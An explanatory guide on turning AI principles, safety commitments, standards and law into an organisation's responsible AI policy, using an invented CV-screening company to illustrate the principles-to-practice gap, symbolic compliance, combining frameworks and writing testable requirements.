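# Using AI principles and safety initiatives to write and run an organisation's responsible AI policy

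## What AI principles and safety initiatives are, and how they reach an organisation

An AI principle is a short, general statement of what artificial intelligence should be or do, such as "AI should be fair". An AI safety initiative is an organised outside effort to make AI safer, such as a set of promises that several companies make together, a code of practice, a shared test or an industry forum. Governments, standards bodies, research groups and companies have produced hundreds of these texts since about 2016. Organisations that build or use AI draw on them when they write a responsible AI policy, the internal rules on what staff may build, buy and release, and who decides in doubtful cases.

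An organisation can copy wording from AI principles or a safety initiative into its own policy in an afternoon, but getting engineers and managers to make different decisions because of it takes more work. It helps to know what kind of text the wording came from.

### Kinds of document

The texts differ in purpose and legal force. Principles state aims. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted by the governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, sets out five: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The governments revised the text in 2023 and 2024, partly to deal with generative AI, and 47 jurisdictions now endorse it, according to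 the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, but a government that adheres to one makes a political commitment, and the other members expect it to do its best to follow it.

A commitment is an organisation's public statement that it will or will not do something. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains eight commitments made by seven companies, including a promise to test the security of AI systems before release, partly with independent experts. Sixteen companies were the first to sign the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish what is now called a frontier safety framework. This is a developer's policy for severe risks from its most capable models, including the thresholds and safeguards it will apply.

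Risk frameworks and management-system standards set out methods for managing AI and its risks. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems through their design, development, use and evaluation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for AI management systems, the processes by which organisations govern their AI. An organisation can obtain a certificate that it has those processes.

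Law is the only kind that binds an organisation whether or not it agrees. The main example is the EU AI Act, a 2024 European Union regulation. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, list its requirements for high-risk systems: technical documentation, data governance, risk management, transparency, performance evaluation, human oversight and continuous monitoring. They also point out that ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, while the Act's requirements apply to each AI system. A company can therefore hold the ISO certificate and still sell a product that falls short of the Act.

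A voluntary standard becomes compulsory for a supplier when a customer writes it into a purchase contract. Many companies first encounter these documents this way, as a line in a buyer's questionnaire.

### From principles to law

Most of the early texts were principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched the web for AI ethics guidelines and found 84, of which 88% had appeared after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The others came from universities, professional societies, non-profits and intergovernmental bodies, with one from a federation of trade unions and one from a political party. More than a third of the 84 came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

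The researchers sorted the contents under eleven principles. None of the eleven featured in every document, but five featured in more than half.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | What the documents disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: source code, use of data, limitations, who is responsible |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether the remedy is better data, testing, a right of appeal or wider social change |
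| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Which harms count: discrimination, loss of privacy, bodily injury, loss of skills |
| Responsibility | 60 | Who answers for a system: developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to protect it by technical means, by more research or by regulation |

So the documents agreed mostly on vocabulary. Jobin and colleagues found that they differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they cover, and how to put them into practice. Some differences depended on the type of author. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits to increase transparency, while companies proposed most of the technical solutions. Companies also wrote about discrimination much less often than about fairness or bias.

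Some of the principles also conflict. Removing bias may require larger and more varied datasets, but respecting privacy may require giving people more control over their data, including the power to withhold it. The guidelines left it unclear which principle should take priority in such a case and who should enforce that decision.

The counts record how many documents touched on a theme, which is weak evidence of how seriously anyone took it. The search may have leaned towards English texts. It also ended on 23 April 2019, a month before the OECD governments adopted their principles, so the list does not include them. The number of texts kept growing, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviews 200.

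In 2023 the largest AI developers began to make joint promises about safety. At the White House that July, they promised to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), let outsiders report vulnerabilities, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks. In Seoul in May 2024, the signatories went further and agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

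The vocabulary shifted at about the same time, at least at OpenAI. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on the company's website from December 2015 to July 2025. "Safe" and its variants rose from 64 uses in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024, while "ethics" and its variants never passed seven in a year. These are raw totals, so part of the rise may only reflect that OpenAI was publishing more, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap between the two words. A reader who searches recent company documents for "ethics" or "fairness" may therefore find little, and may have to look under "safety" and "risk".

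By 2025 and 2026, organisations were basing more of their responsible AI work on standards and law. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that 11% of businesses had no responsible AI policy, down from 24%. Asked which rules had influenced their practice, 60% of respondents named the EU's data protection regulation, 36% named ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% named the NIST framework. These survey answers don't show whether having a policy changed any decisions.

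The documents are still changing. *Information technology* (2026), published in May by Slovenia's standards body, SIST, is ISO/IEC 42001 reissued as a European standard. But Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos note that ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, the officially recognised kind that a company can use to show that it meets the AI Act, and that the harmonised standards were still in development when they did their study. In the United States, NIST is rewriting its framework. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House directed the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. An organisation that has based its rules on version 1.0 would be wise to record which version it used.

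### An example company

An invented company will serve as the example throughout to show how such texts reach an organisation. It has 400 staff and sells one main product, a tool that screens CVs for employers in the EU and the US. The tool uses a language model to read each application, compares it with the job description, and gives the recruiter a score, a short explanation and a ranked list. The company buys access to the model from a large AI developer rather than training its own.

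The organisation that builds a model or system is usually called the developer, and the one that puts it to use is called the deployer. The example company is the developer of the screening tool, the employers who buy the tool are its deployers, and the supplier is the developer of the underlying model.

All the kinds of document described above affect this company, but in different ways. Its founders took three principles from the OECD text and promised on the website that the tool would be fair, transparent and under human control. The Seoul commitments cover only the most capable general-purpose models, so they concern the company's supplier and affect the company indirectly. A German customer has asked about ISO/IEC 42001. The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, so some of what the founders promised voluntarily is also a legal duty for European sales.

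### Three levels, and one principle followed through them

Rules for AI operate at three levels. Legislators, standards bodies and groups of companies write them for a whole industry. Each organisation adapts them into policies, which its development teams may or may not build into products. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, who use this division, focus on the step from organisation to team. They call it the "last mile", a logistics term for delivery to individual addresses, which is disproportionately hard compared with setting up the distribution network.

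They studied that step inside a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was also the AI governance officer. The firm already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and so had policies and procedures. The researchers think such a certificate does not by itself make developers aware of what a given product must log, document or disclose. The case can't show how common the problem is, because it covers one small firm where one of the two researchers worked. But companies guard their processes, so outsiders seldom get to watch development teams, which is why most of the research has stayed at the two upper levels.

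Human oversight is a good principle to trace from international guidance down to a product, because nearly everyone endorses it and it has to end up as a control someone can use. At the industry level, the OECD governments call for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", appropriate to the context. Since the 2024 revision they have also called for means to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. A product needs one feature to let a recruiter reverse a single rejection and another to let a manager switch the tool off. A policy that promises only "human oversight" leaves the team to guess which its author meant.

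Stanford HAI illustrates the idea with a hiring example that is much closer to a rule. In it, an employer who uses an AI screening tool must tell candidates about the AI, explain the key factors, give them a clear way to ask for human reconsideration, and have a person review all adverse decisions.

The example company applies this in its policy. A recruiter reviews every rejection before it takes effect and can reverse it. The head of product can suspend scoring for any customer within an hour.

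The team now has to design a screen. The designer puts two buttons beside each candidate, "Advance" and "Reject", and an engineer adds a switch to the administrator's console that stops the scoring. The switch is simple, but the "Reject" button raises questions that the policy did not answer. The policy does not say whether a recruiter has reviewed an application if they saw the score but never opened the CV, or whether they may reject people in bulk. Suppose 900 people apply for a job, and the recruiter sorts the list by score, reads the top 40 applications and rejects the other 860 with one click. The software has then made the decision for those 860 candidates, even though a person pressed the button.

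### The principles-to-practice gap

The principles-to-practice gap is the difference between the principles an organisation has adopted and those reflected in its engineering and deployment decisions. The company in the case of the 860 candidates has adopted the principle of human control, but a score determines the outcome in its product. Such a gap can have two causes, and fixing one does little to fix the other.

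Sometimes the policy never becomes specific. Nobody at the company wrote down what "review" means, so the engineer who built bulk rejection broke no rule and may have thought the feature helpful. Jobin and colleagues saw the same weakness in the published guidelines, where several principles were not linked to the requirements that would put them into effect. A company that copies such a text will also be missing those requirements. A requirement is an internal rule specific enough that two people would agree whether a system meets it, such as "The recruiter must open each CV before the Reject button becomes active."

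In other cases the policy is specific and people don't follow it. Suppose the company has that rule. A large customer complains that opening every CV is slow, a sales manager promises a fix by the end of the quarter, and the team ships bulk rejection anyway. Everyone understood the rule, so better drafting would not have helped. The company needed somebody with the authority to hold the release, or a check that would have caught the violation.

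The team could also appear to comply by keeping bulk rejection and adding a tick box for the recruiter labelled "I have reviewed these candidates." The company would then have a record of human review for all 860 people, but the decisions would be unchanged. This is symbolic compliance, which means producing the documents or bodies that a rule asks for without changing the decisions it was meant to affect. Wilfley and colleagues survey writing on "ethics-washing", in which critics argue that companies use ethical language to protect their reputations. Some companies surely do, but nobody in the bulk-rejection example needs to be cynical for symbolic compliance to happen, and a manager who looks only for bad faith will miss most of it.

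A quick way to tell the cases apart is to show two engineers the policy and the product and ask each separately whether the product complies. If they disagree, the company has no requirement yet. If they agree that it does not comply, the company has a requirement and somebody set it aside. The tick-box is harder to catch because both engineers may say the product complies. Someone then has to look at how recruiters use it.

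Ruster and Davis, whose fieldwork with three AI start-ups Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos cite, object to the idea of a "gap" between principles and practice, arguing that each keeps reshaping the other as the work goes on. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos agree to the extent that no organisation closes the gap permanently. That seems right for the example company. It settled bulk rejection in the spring, but will have to settle much the same question in the autumn, when a customer asks for rejection emails that go out automatically overnight.

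## Choosing external documents and combining them into one list

The example company would do better with a single list of requirements that staff can check before they build anything than by settling such questions one customer request at a time. Most entries will come from outside documents, and there are far more of those than a firm of 400 people can follow. *Responsible AI guidance compass for businesses*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, links the surge in frameworks to growing complexity for companies, because jurisdictions define risk management differently and understanding of AI risks is still changing.

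The company therefore has to pick a few documents and merge them, so that an engineer can work from one list instead of four.

### Which documents to use

The company has to follow the law, so its lawyers can start by listing the laws that apply. The EU AI Act covers the screening tool, data protection law covers the CVs, and anti-discrimination law applies wherever a customer hires. The company can choose among other documents by checking whether each one fits its role, whether it is binding or likely to become binding, how specific it is, who wrote it, whether someone keeps it up to date, and whether customers ask for it.

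A company's role rules out many texts. The Seoul commitments concern the company's supplier rather than the company. The OECD describes the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process code of conduct as targeted at advanced AI systems, so it also mainly concerns the supplier. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a future NIST text for operators of critical infrastructure, including their industrial control systems, so a CV-screening company can leave it out.

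Terms for roles also need care because their meanings differ between documents. In the OECD's AI principles, deploying a system means making it available for use. The OECD notes that in the EU AI Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The example company deploys its tool in the OECD's sense, but under the Act the deployers are the employers who use it. A policy writer who copies a deployer's duty from the Act but applies the OECD's definition will assign that duty to the wrong company.

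Whether a document is binding is partly a matter of degree. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* and the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises it is based on are both voluntary, but the Guidelines have a complaints system. Any person or organisation can bring a case against a company to a National Contact Point, a government-backed office that offers mediation and must issue a final statement. The OECD also reports that lawmakers increasingly build due diligence expectations from the Guidelines into legislation, and laws can refer to voluntary standards too. A company that follows such a text early may avoid rework later.

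Specific texts are easier to use. An engineer can't work out what to do from "AI systems should be secure". NIST's preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, which belongs to its separate Cybersecurity Framework, is much closer to a task list. Examples in Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* include issuing each AI system its own identity and credentials, and restricting AI agents from running arbitrary code. An engineer can check whether either has been done. However, specific texts have a narrower scope, and this one may still change.

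Knowing who wrote a document, and what their interests were, can help readers find what it leaves out. Jobin and colleagues found that company guidelines gave relatively little attention to discrimination, which matters a good deal to anyone writing rules for a hiring tool. Two OECD bodies, one responsible for AI governance and the other for responsible business conduct, jointly oversaw the due diligence guidance. Advocacy groups and trade unions also spent two years pressing for a stronger text, according to OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that took part.

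The company's list needs upkeep because its sources change. NIST, for example, is revising version 1.0 of its framework and has also added to it. The most useful addition for the example company is a profile on generative AI from July 2024. A profile applies the framework to one technology or sector, and NIST says this one can help organisations identify risks particular to generative AI and choose actions to manage them. After an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST also began replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in its communications, though the team behind the framework has kept its old name. Whoever looks after the list should keep a dated copy of each source, since a saved link or search term may stop working.

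The OECD observes that business customers increasingly include AI risk management in their procurement. The German customer's question about ISO/IEC 42001 is a good reason to put that standard on the list, even if the company's own staff prefer another text. But it doesn't justify leaving other texts off, because job applicants don't buy the tool or send questionnaires, so customers' questions may not reflect their concerns.

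### What other organisations use

The most useful recent figures come from the survey in the AI Index. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) says that about 500 organisations in various industries and regions responded between December 2025 and January 2026, with no responses from China. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment decisions. McKinsey calls this its 2026 survey, while Stanford HAI labels the same results 2025, so they are easy to mistake for two surveys.

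Respondents could name several influences on their responsible AI decisions.

| Influence | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not offered | 36% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Not offered | 33% |
| US executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
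| None | 17% | 12% |

Two EU laws lead the table. The OECD principles, from which the example company's founders took their website promises, come last among the named documents. Their decline may mean little, because the 2025 survey offered ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as answers for the first time, and some respondents who would once have picked the OECD principles may have picked one of those instead. Because these two options are new, the survey also can't show whether they are becoming more popular.

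The fall to 11% in the share of businesses without a responsible AI policy also calls for some caution. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that the previous round covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, so the two samples differ in size and perhaps in make-up. People who work on AI governance are also more likely to work in organisations that have a policy. The 11% figure comes from a question about what responsible AI policies had achieved, to which 20% of respondents answered "none" or "no significant impact".

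When asked what stood in the way of responsible AI measures, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, 48% named resources or budget, 41% named regulatory uncertainty, and 38% named technical limitations. Only 14% named a lack of executive support. If knowledge and money are scarce, a company makes the shortage worse by adopting eight overlapping documents, because somebody has to read each one, explain it and keep it current. The company is probably better off with three or four documents that its staff understand.

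### Six documents compared

The table below compares six voluntary documents that a policy writer is likely to come across. The last is AILuminate, a shared test from the industry consortium MLCommons.

| Document | What it gives a policy writer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI (February 2026) | Six steps for finding and dealing with harms, many practical examples, and tables of related provisions in other texts | A full list of the harms to look for; pass marks for a product |
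| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its profiles | A common structure for managing risk, a playbook, and a profile on generative AI | A fixed level of acceptable risk; a settled text, while the revision lasts |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an organisation's processes, from leadership and planning to evaluation and improvement, with an annex on AI policies and impact assessment | How well a given product must perform |
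| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Expectations for developers of advanced AI, with a framework for reporting on them | Detail for ordinary business software and the firms that use it |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | A model for setting risk thresholds and saying what happens when a system crosses them | Everyday harms such as unfair rejection |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Safety ratings for models, in ordinary use and under attack | Who is responsible for what; whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly |

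Five of the six documents describe what an organisation should do but give no measure of how well its product should work. The sixth, AILuminate, measures the model rather than the product. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, and that every model tested did worse when testers tried to get round its safeguards. The example company can ask its supplier for such a rating, which would show how the model responds to dangerous requests but not whether the screening tool marks down applicants over 50. Stanford HAI also notes that fairness depends heavily on context, and that a measure suited to hiring may be wrong for medical diagnosis, so the company will have to write its own fairness test.

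It chooses four documents. The EU AI Act is compulsory for European sales, and a customer has asked about ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework is familiar to American buyers, and its generative AI profile suits a tool built on a language model. The OECD guidance is included because it covers the people a system harms, including how to remedy that harm. It turns the other three texts into questions for the supplier.

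### The OECD guidance and its tables

The OECD uses "due diligence" to mean looking for harm that a business might cause or be connected with, and dealing with it. The OECD addresses three groups: suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and money; organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems; and organisations that use them. A business can belong to more than one group. The example company belongs to the second group because it adapts a model and runs the resulting system. Its customers belong to the third.

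All three groups follow the same six steps. The descriptions below of the last four steps draw on *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

1. **Embed responsible conduct in policies and management systems.** Senior managers oversee AI due diligence, and the board has responsibility for responsible conduct more broadly.
2. **Identify and assess harms.** The company scans its activities for risk, then studies the most serious risks in depth. It ranks them by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it.
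3. **Cease, prevent and mitigate.** This includes preparing a response plan before release and having a way to pause a system when serious harm is imminent. The switch in the example company's administrator console would do for the second.
4. **Track results.** The company checks whether its measures worked and looks for risks it missed.
5. **Communicate.** It discloses significant harms and what it did about them, with allowance for commercial secrets.
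6. **Provide remedy.** Where possible, it restores people to the position they would have been in without the harm. For a wrongly rejected applicant that could mean reopening the application or, if somebody else has the job, compensation.

The numbering is a little misleading, because the OECD expects companies to carry out the steps at the same time and keep repeating them.

How much a company must do depends on its part in the harm. The OECD distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. One of its scenarios is close to the example company's position. In it, a firm sells software that monitors workers' emails and flags negative remarks about their employer. A customer that has reportedly been fined for union-busting uses the software to help decide whom to dismiss. The seller has contributed to the harm because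 it built a product whose intended use was likely to cause damage, did not include sufficient safeguards, and sold it to a buyer with a bad record. In a variant, a university gets the software for a research study but also uses it to secretly monitor its own staff. The seller has not contributed to that harm because it could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse.

By this reasoning, the example company can't say that employers alone are responsible for bulk rejection, because it designed the button. A company that contributes to a harm should stop contributing and help to remedy its share.

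OECD Watch was disappointed with the final guidance, mainly because it does not list and illustrate the wide range of harms that AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society. OECD Watch also wanted the OECD to warn about repressive governments using AI, and to spell out what other AI laws and standards lack. It still considers the guidance useful, partly because the six steps cover matters that many of those laws and standards miss.

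The omission was deliberate. The OECD says it took a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the text would not go out of date, and left each business to identify its own priorities. That is fair, since a list of AI harms from 2022 would have had little on chatbots that act as companions. But the approach gives too little help to the companies that need it most. A team with no experience of discrimination cases may follow all six steps and never think to check whether its tool penalises people who took two years off work because of illness. The guidance does list high-risk uses taken from other frameworks, including software for sorting CVs, so the example company can learn that its product is risky. It must look elsewhere for what to test, and equality law and past discrimination cases are good places to start.

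The most convenient part of the guidance for a policy writer is a set of tables, one at the beginning of each step, showing where other texts deal with the same matter. Freshfields counts about 20 frameworks in them. Such a table is a crosswalk. NIST publishes crosswalks for its own framework too. For the step on identifying and assessing harms, the OECD points to these provisions, among others:

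| Text | Related provisions |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Article 9(2), on known and foreseeable risks; Article 55(1), on general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Parts of clauses 6 and 8; Annex A.5, on assessing the impacts of AI systems |
| NIST framework | Govern 1 and 4; Map 1 to 5 |
| Hiroshima code | Principles 1, 2, 6 and 7 |

This can save days of reading. But the OECD states that the table "is not an equivalency framework", because the texts' expectations differ in scope and nature. For example, the EU AI Act row includes Article 9(2), which applies to the example company's product, and Article 55(1), which is about the most powerful general-purpose models and so could concern the supplier but not the company. The NIST entries are voluntary, and ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes. A company could meet any one of these provisions without meeting the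 others.

The entries also differ in how much of each document they cover. In the table for the first step, the entry for South Korea's AI law is a single article. The NIST entry, "Govern", covers a whole branch of the framework, and the entry for Singapore's testing framework runs from item 1.1.1 to item 9.6.3. Placing two texts in neighbouring rows therefore doesn't show that they have the same requirements.

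OECD's earlier *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023) found that all the risk management frameworks it covered follow a similar, sometimes functionally equivalent, process. This is compatible with the later finding, because texts can share a sequence of steps and still expect different things at each one. Texts also use different names for the same activity. According to an annex to the guidance, "define", "identify", "map" and "scope" refer to broadly the same set of actions in different instruments. A crosswalk is very good for spotting that kind of duplication.

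### Combining the documents

The example company now has four documents and wants one list. All the counts that follow are invented.

Two people split the documents into provisions, each containing a single demand. A sentence often contains several demands. For instance, one item in the OECD guidance recommends giving senior managers oversight of AI due diligence and giving the board responsibility for responsible conduct. The company could do the first and neglect the second, so these become two provisions. They set aside anything that doesn't concern the company, such as rules for training large models, and note why. They end up with 60 provisions: 22 from the EU AI Act, 15 from ISO/IEC 42001, 13 from the NIST framework and 10 from the OECD guidance.

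**Grouping.** Next they grouped provisions on the same matter, using the OECD's tables as a first draft and then reading the originals. The 60 provisions fall into 22 groups. The largest, on risk assessment, has seven provisions, and five groups have only one each. Dropping those five because no other document supports them would be a mistake. The company chose the OECD guidance partly for its treatment of remedy, which the OECD says other frameworks cover less fully, so a provision on remedy is likely to be the only one in its group.

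**Choosing the wording.** Each group becomes one requirement, based on the strictest or most specific provision in it. If these are different provisions, the company combines them. For risk assessment, it takes the duty from the AI Act, which is the strictest text because it is law. It takes the timing from the OECD, which is more specific about repeating the assessment regularly and after a significant change, such as entering a new country, launching a new product or restructuring the business.

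Some provisions conflict in a way that leaves no strictest one to pick. For example, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently, but its privacy provisions favour collecting less personal data. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which gains in privacy reduced fairness, and says there is no framework for handling such trade-offs. The company should enter both provisions in the list, mark the conflict and have a named manager decide it. Otherwise, the person compiling the list may choose one without anyone else knowing there was a decision to make.

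For each requirement in the list, the company records every provision it came from, the version of each document and, for laws, the date the duty begins to apply. When NIST publishes its revised framework, the company can then find the entries that depend on version 1.0 without rebuilding the list.

**Comparing with current practice.** Finally, somebody checks each requirement against what the company does now. That means looking at the product and its records, because a manager's description of the process tends to be a description of how it is supposed to work. Four of the 22 entries might look like this:

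| Requirement | Sources | Wording based on | Current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board approves the AI policy, which names a responsible senior manager | EU AI Act, Article 17(1); ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A.2; NIST, Govern; OECD, step 1 | OECD | Met |
| The product lead lists known and foreseeable harms to applicants, and revises the list before the tool enters a new country | EU AI Act, Article 9(2); ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A.5; NIST, Map; OECD, step 2 | EU AI Act for the duty, OECD for the timing | Gap: one list, written at launch |
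| The recruiter must open each CV before the Reject button becomes active | EU AI Act, Article 14; OECD, step 2 | The company's own rule, stricter than either source | Met since the spring |
| A rejected applicant can report an error and have the application reconsidered | OECD, step 6 | OECD | Gap: applicants have nobody to contact |

The company already meets 14 requirements and has 8 gaps. The 14 it meets are worth recording, because staff who know that a feature meets a requirement are less likely to remove it in a redesign.

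Copying another firm's list would have been quicker, but it would not have matched the company's own risks. If the company had copied its supplier's published safety policy, it would now have careful rules about biological weapons and none about applicants' complaints. Copying from an average business would not work either. In the AI Index survey, 74% of respondents considered inaccuracy a relevant risk, but only 30% said the same of equity and fairness, and 22% were actively working to reduce that risk. Those priorities may be sensible for a firm that uses AI to summarise invoices, but they are badly wrong for a company that helps decide who gets a job interview. Another firm's list is still useful at the end, to check for anything the company has forgotten.

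A second mistake is to treat the mapping as proof of compliance. For example, a buyer asks in a questionnaire whether the tool complies with Article 9 of the EU AI Act. A salesperson finds Article 9 in the company's table, sees an ISO/IEC 42001 provision beside it, remembers that the company is preparing for ISO certification, and ticks "yes". But the row shows only that both texts deal with risk assessment, and in this example it also records a gap. Even an ISO certificate would not prove compliance with Article 9. The OECD warns that companies should not rely on its own guidance as "a blueprint for compliance", and the same caution applies to a table derived from it. To answer the buyer, somebody has to read Article 9 and compare it with the evidence about the tool.

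The mistake that is hardest to notice happens when choosing the wording. A team with a deadline can pick the provision from each group that the product already satisfies. On risk assessment, it might write "The company assesses the risks of its AI systems", which the list from launch day would arguably meet. If the team does this throughout, the 8 gaps could shrink to 3 without any change to the code. Every requirement would still have a respectable source, so an outsider who checked the references would find nothing wrong. To guard against this, someone who doesn't yet know which provisions the product meets could choose the wording. The team could also keep the rejected provisions visible beside the chosen one, with a reason for passing over anything stricter.

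Eight gaps are probably too many to close at once, so the organisation can use the OECD's measures of severity and likelihood to decide which to close first. Suppose another of the eight is that nobody tests the tool for bias when the supplier updates the model. An undetected bias could affect thousands of applicants, most of whom would never learn why they were rejected, and the jobs would be filled by the time anyone noticed. This gap therefore comes first. The out-of-date list of harms comes soon after, because it determines what the bias test should look for. If the remaining gaps include a missing signature on a training record, that one can wait.

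## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

The example company's most urgent gap is the missing bias test. The founders' promise of fairness doesn't specify which applicants to compare, what to count, or how big a difference is too big, so somebody has to decide these things to write the test.

### The case against principles, and some replies

Mittelstadt (2019) makes a well-known argument in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. By 2019, many AI initiatives had settled on principles that closely resembled those of medical ethics, which have had real influence on doctors. Mittelstadt doubts that AI principles will have similar influence, because AI development lacks four features of medicine.

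Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to act in the patient's interest. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. At the example company, employers pay for the tool, but its results affect applicants. Medicine also has a long professional history, in which abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to specific rules. It has proven methods for turning principles into practice, including ethics committees and professional boards that judge difficult cases. It also has legal and professional sanctions. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, while most countries don't require software engineers to have a licence.

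The lack of proven methods matters most to someone writing requirements. Mittelstadt argues that nobody can deduce a requirement from a principle alone. The writer has to add facts about the technology and its use, and make a value judgement at each step. People who agree on the principle therefore haven't necessarily agreed on the requirement. Dozens of governments endorse fairness, but their endorsement doesn't support comparing pass rates instead of error rates, so a company has to justify that decision separately.

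In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) argues that AI principles are meaningless because people can define "justice" or "well-being" to suit a product they have already designed. Munn also calls the principles isolated, because the industry and its training courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless, because there is no penalty for breaking them. In Munn's view, they also do damage by using up money and expertise that could go to better work.

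In one experiment that Munn cites, researchers told software developers and students to consider their professional association's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference from a control group. In interviews at five companies, every participant said that ethics was important but that their AI development took no account of it. But these studies only show what happens when people know of a principle and nothing else changes. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of codes of ethics in general, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect, but that codes did have an effect when organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them. This is a good argument for doing more than publishing principles on a website.

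Principles are still useful for setting an agenda. *From What to How* (2019), a review of AI ethics tools, describes shared principles as a common framework that makes it easier for people to design AI together, though it also acknowledges a large gap between principles and practice. Critics can also cite principles when they object to a system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors compare a system with the company's declared principles before release. If the founders had promised nothing about fairness, an employee who objected to the tool's results would have a weaker case.

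Principles can be made specific. Munn thinks this is difficult and perhaps impossible, since a team must first settle competing demands and then build the answer into a product. Yet one alternative Munn recommends is to break "ethics" down into measurable metrics and discrete goals, which is very close to writing requirements. Munn's objections are strongest against a company that never does this. Mittelstadt's point about sanctions predates the EU AI Act, which now supplies some of the missing legal accountability for hiring tools.

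### The parts of a requirement

Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about how they applied the Australian government's AI principles. Some principles, such as environmental well-being, often remained indirect objectives that nobody could verify. One interviewee said a project leader might describe a project as improving forecasts of grass yields, which makes people feel good about the environmental benefit. Such a goal may be sincere, but no result would count as failing it. The interviewees all came from one public agency, so the study is weak evidence of how common this is in business.

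A testable requirement needs seven parts. The founders of the example company also promised transparency, and the tool shows the recruiter a short explanation with each score. "Explanations must be accurate" is a reasonable first draft of a requirement. The table uses invented figures to show a version the team can test.

| Part | Question it answers | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems, users and situations does it cover? | Every explanation shown with a score, in English or German |
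| Measure | What does the team count? | The share of explanations that name something in the CV that affected the score |
| Threshold | What result is good enough? | At least 95% in each language |
| Test data | Which cases does the team use? | 400 past applications, 200 per language, replaced every year |
| Owner | Who has to get it done? | The lead engineer for scoring |
| Evidence | What record shows the result? | A dated report with the model version and all 400 results |
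| Consequence | What happens if the tool falls short? | The new version does not go to customers who use that language |

**Scope** comes first because it determines who gets left out. The rule that a recruiter must open each CV before the Reject button becomes active doesn't work if a customer connects the tool to its own HR software and rejects people there, where the button doesn't exist. The rule has to cover these customers too, or it will protect only applicants whose employer uses the company's own screen.

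**The measure** is usually the hardest part. The team can test an explanation by removing what it names from the CV and running the tool again. For example, if the explanation attributes a score to five years of payroll experience, the tester deletes those lines. Asking recruiters whether the explanations seem accurate is easier but almost useless, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with the score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and vary by up to 2 points when the tool reads the same CV twice. The team might then count the explanation as accurate only if the score falls by more than 5 points. Deleting lines also shortens the CV, which could itself lower the score, so the team should record this weakness alongside the measure.

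**The threshold** should be set before anyone sees a result, because a team that has just measured 91% will find it easy to justify a threshold of 90%. It can be based on the law, on how well people do the same job, or on the harm that errors cause. It also helps to work out how many people a percentage represents. If the tool scores 500,000 applications a year, a 5% failure rate means up to 25,000 misleading explanations, and the company may decide that a 95% threshold is too low.

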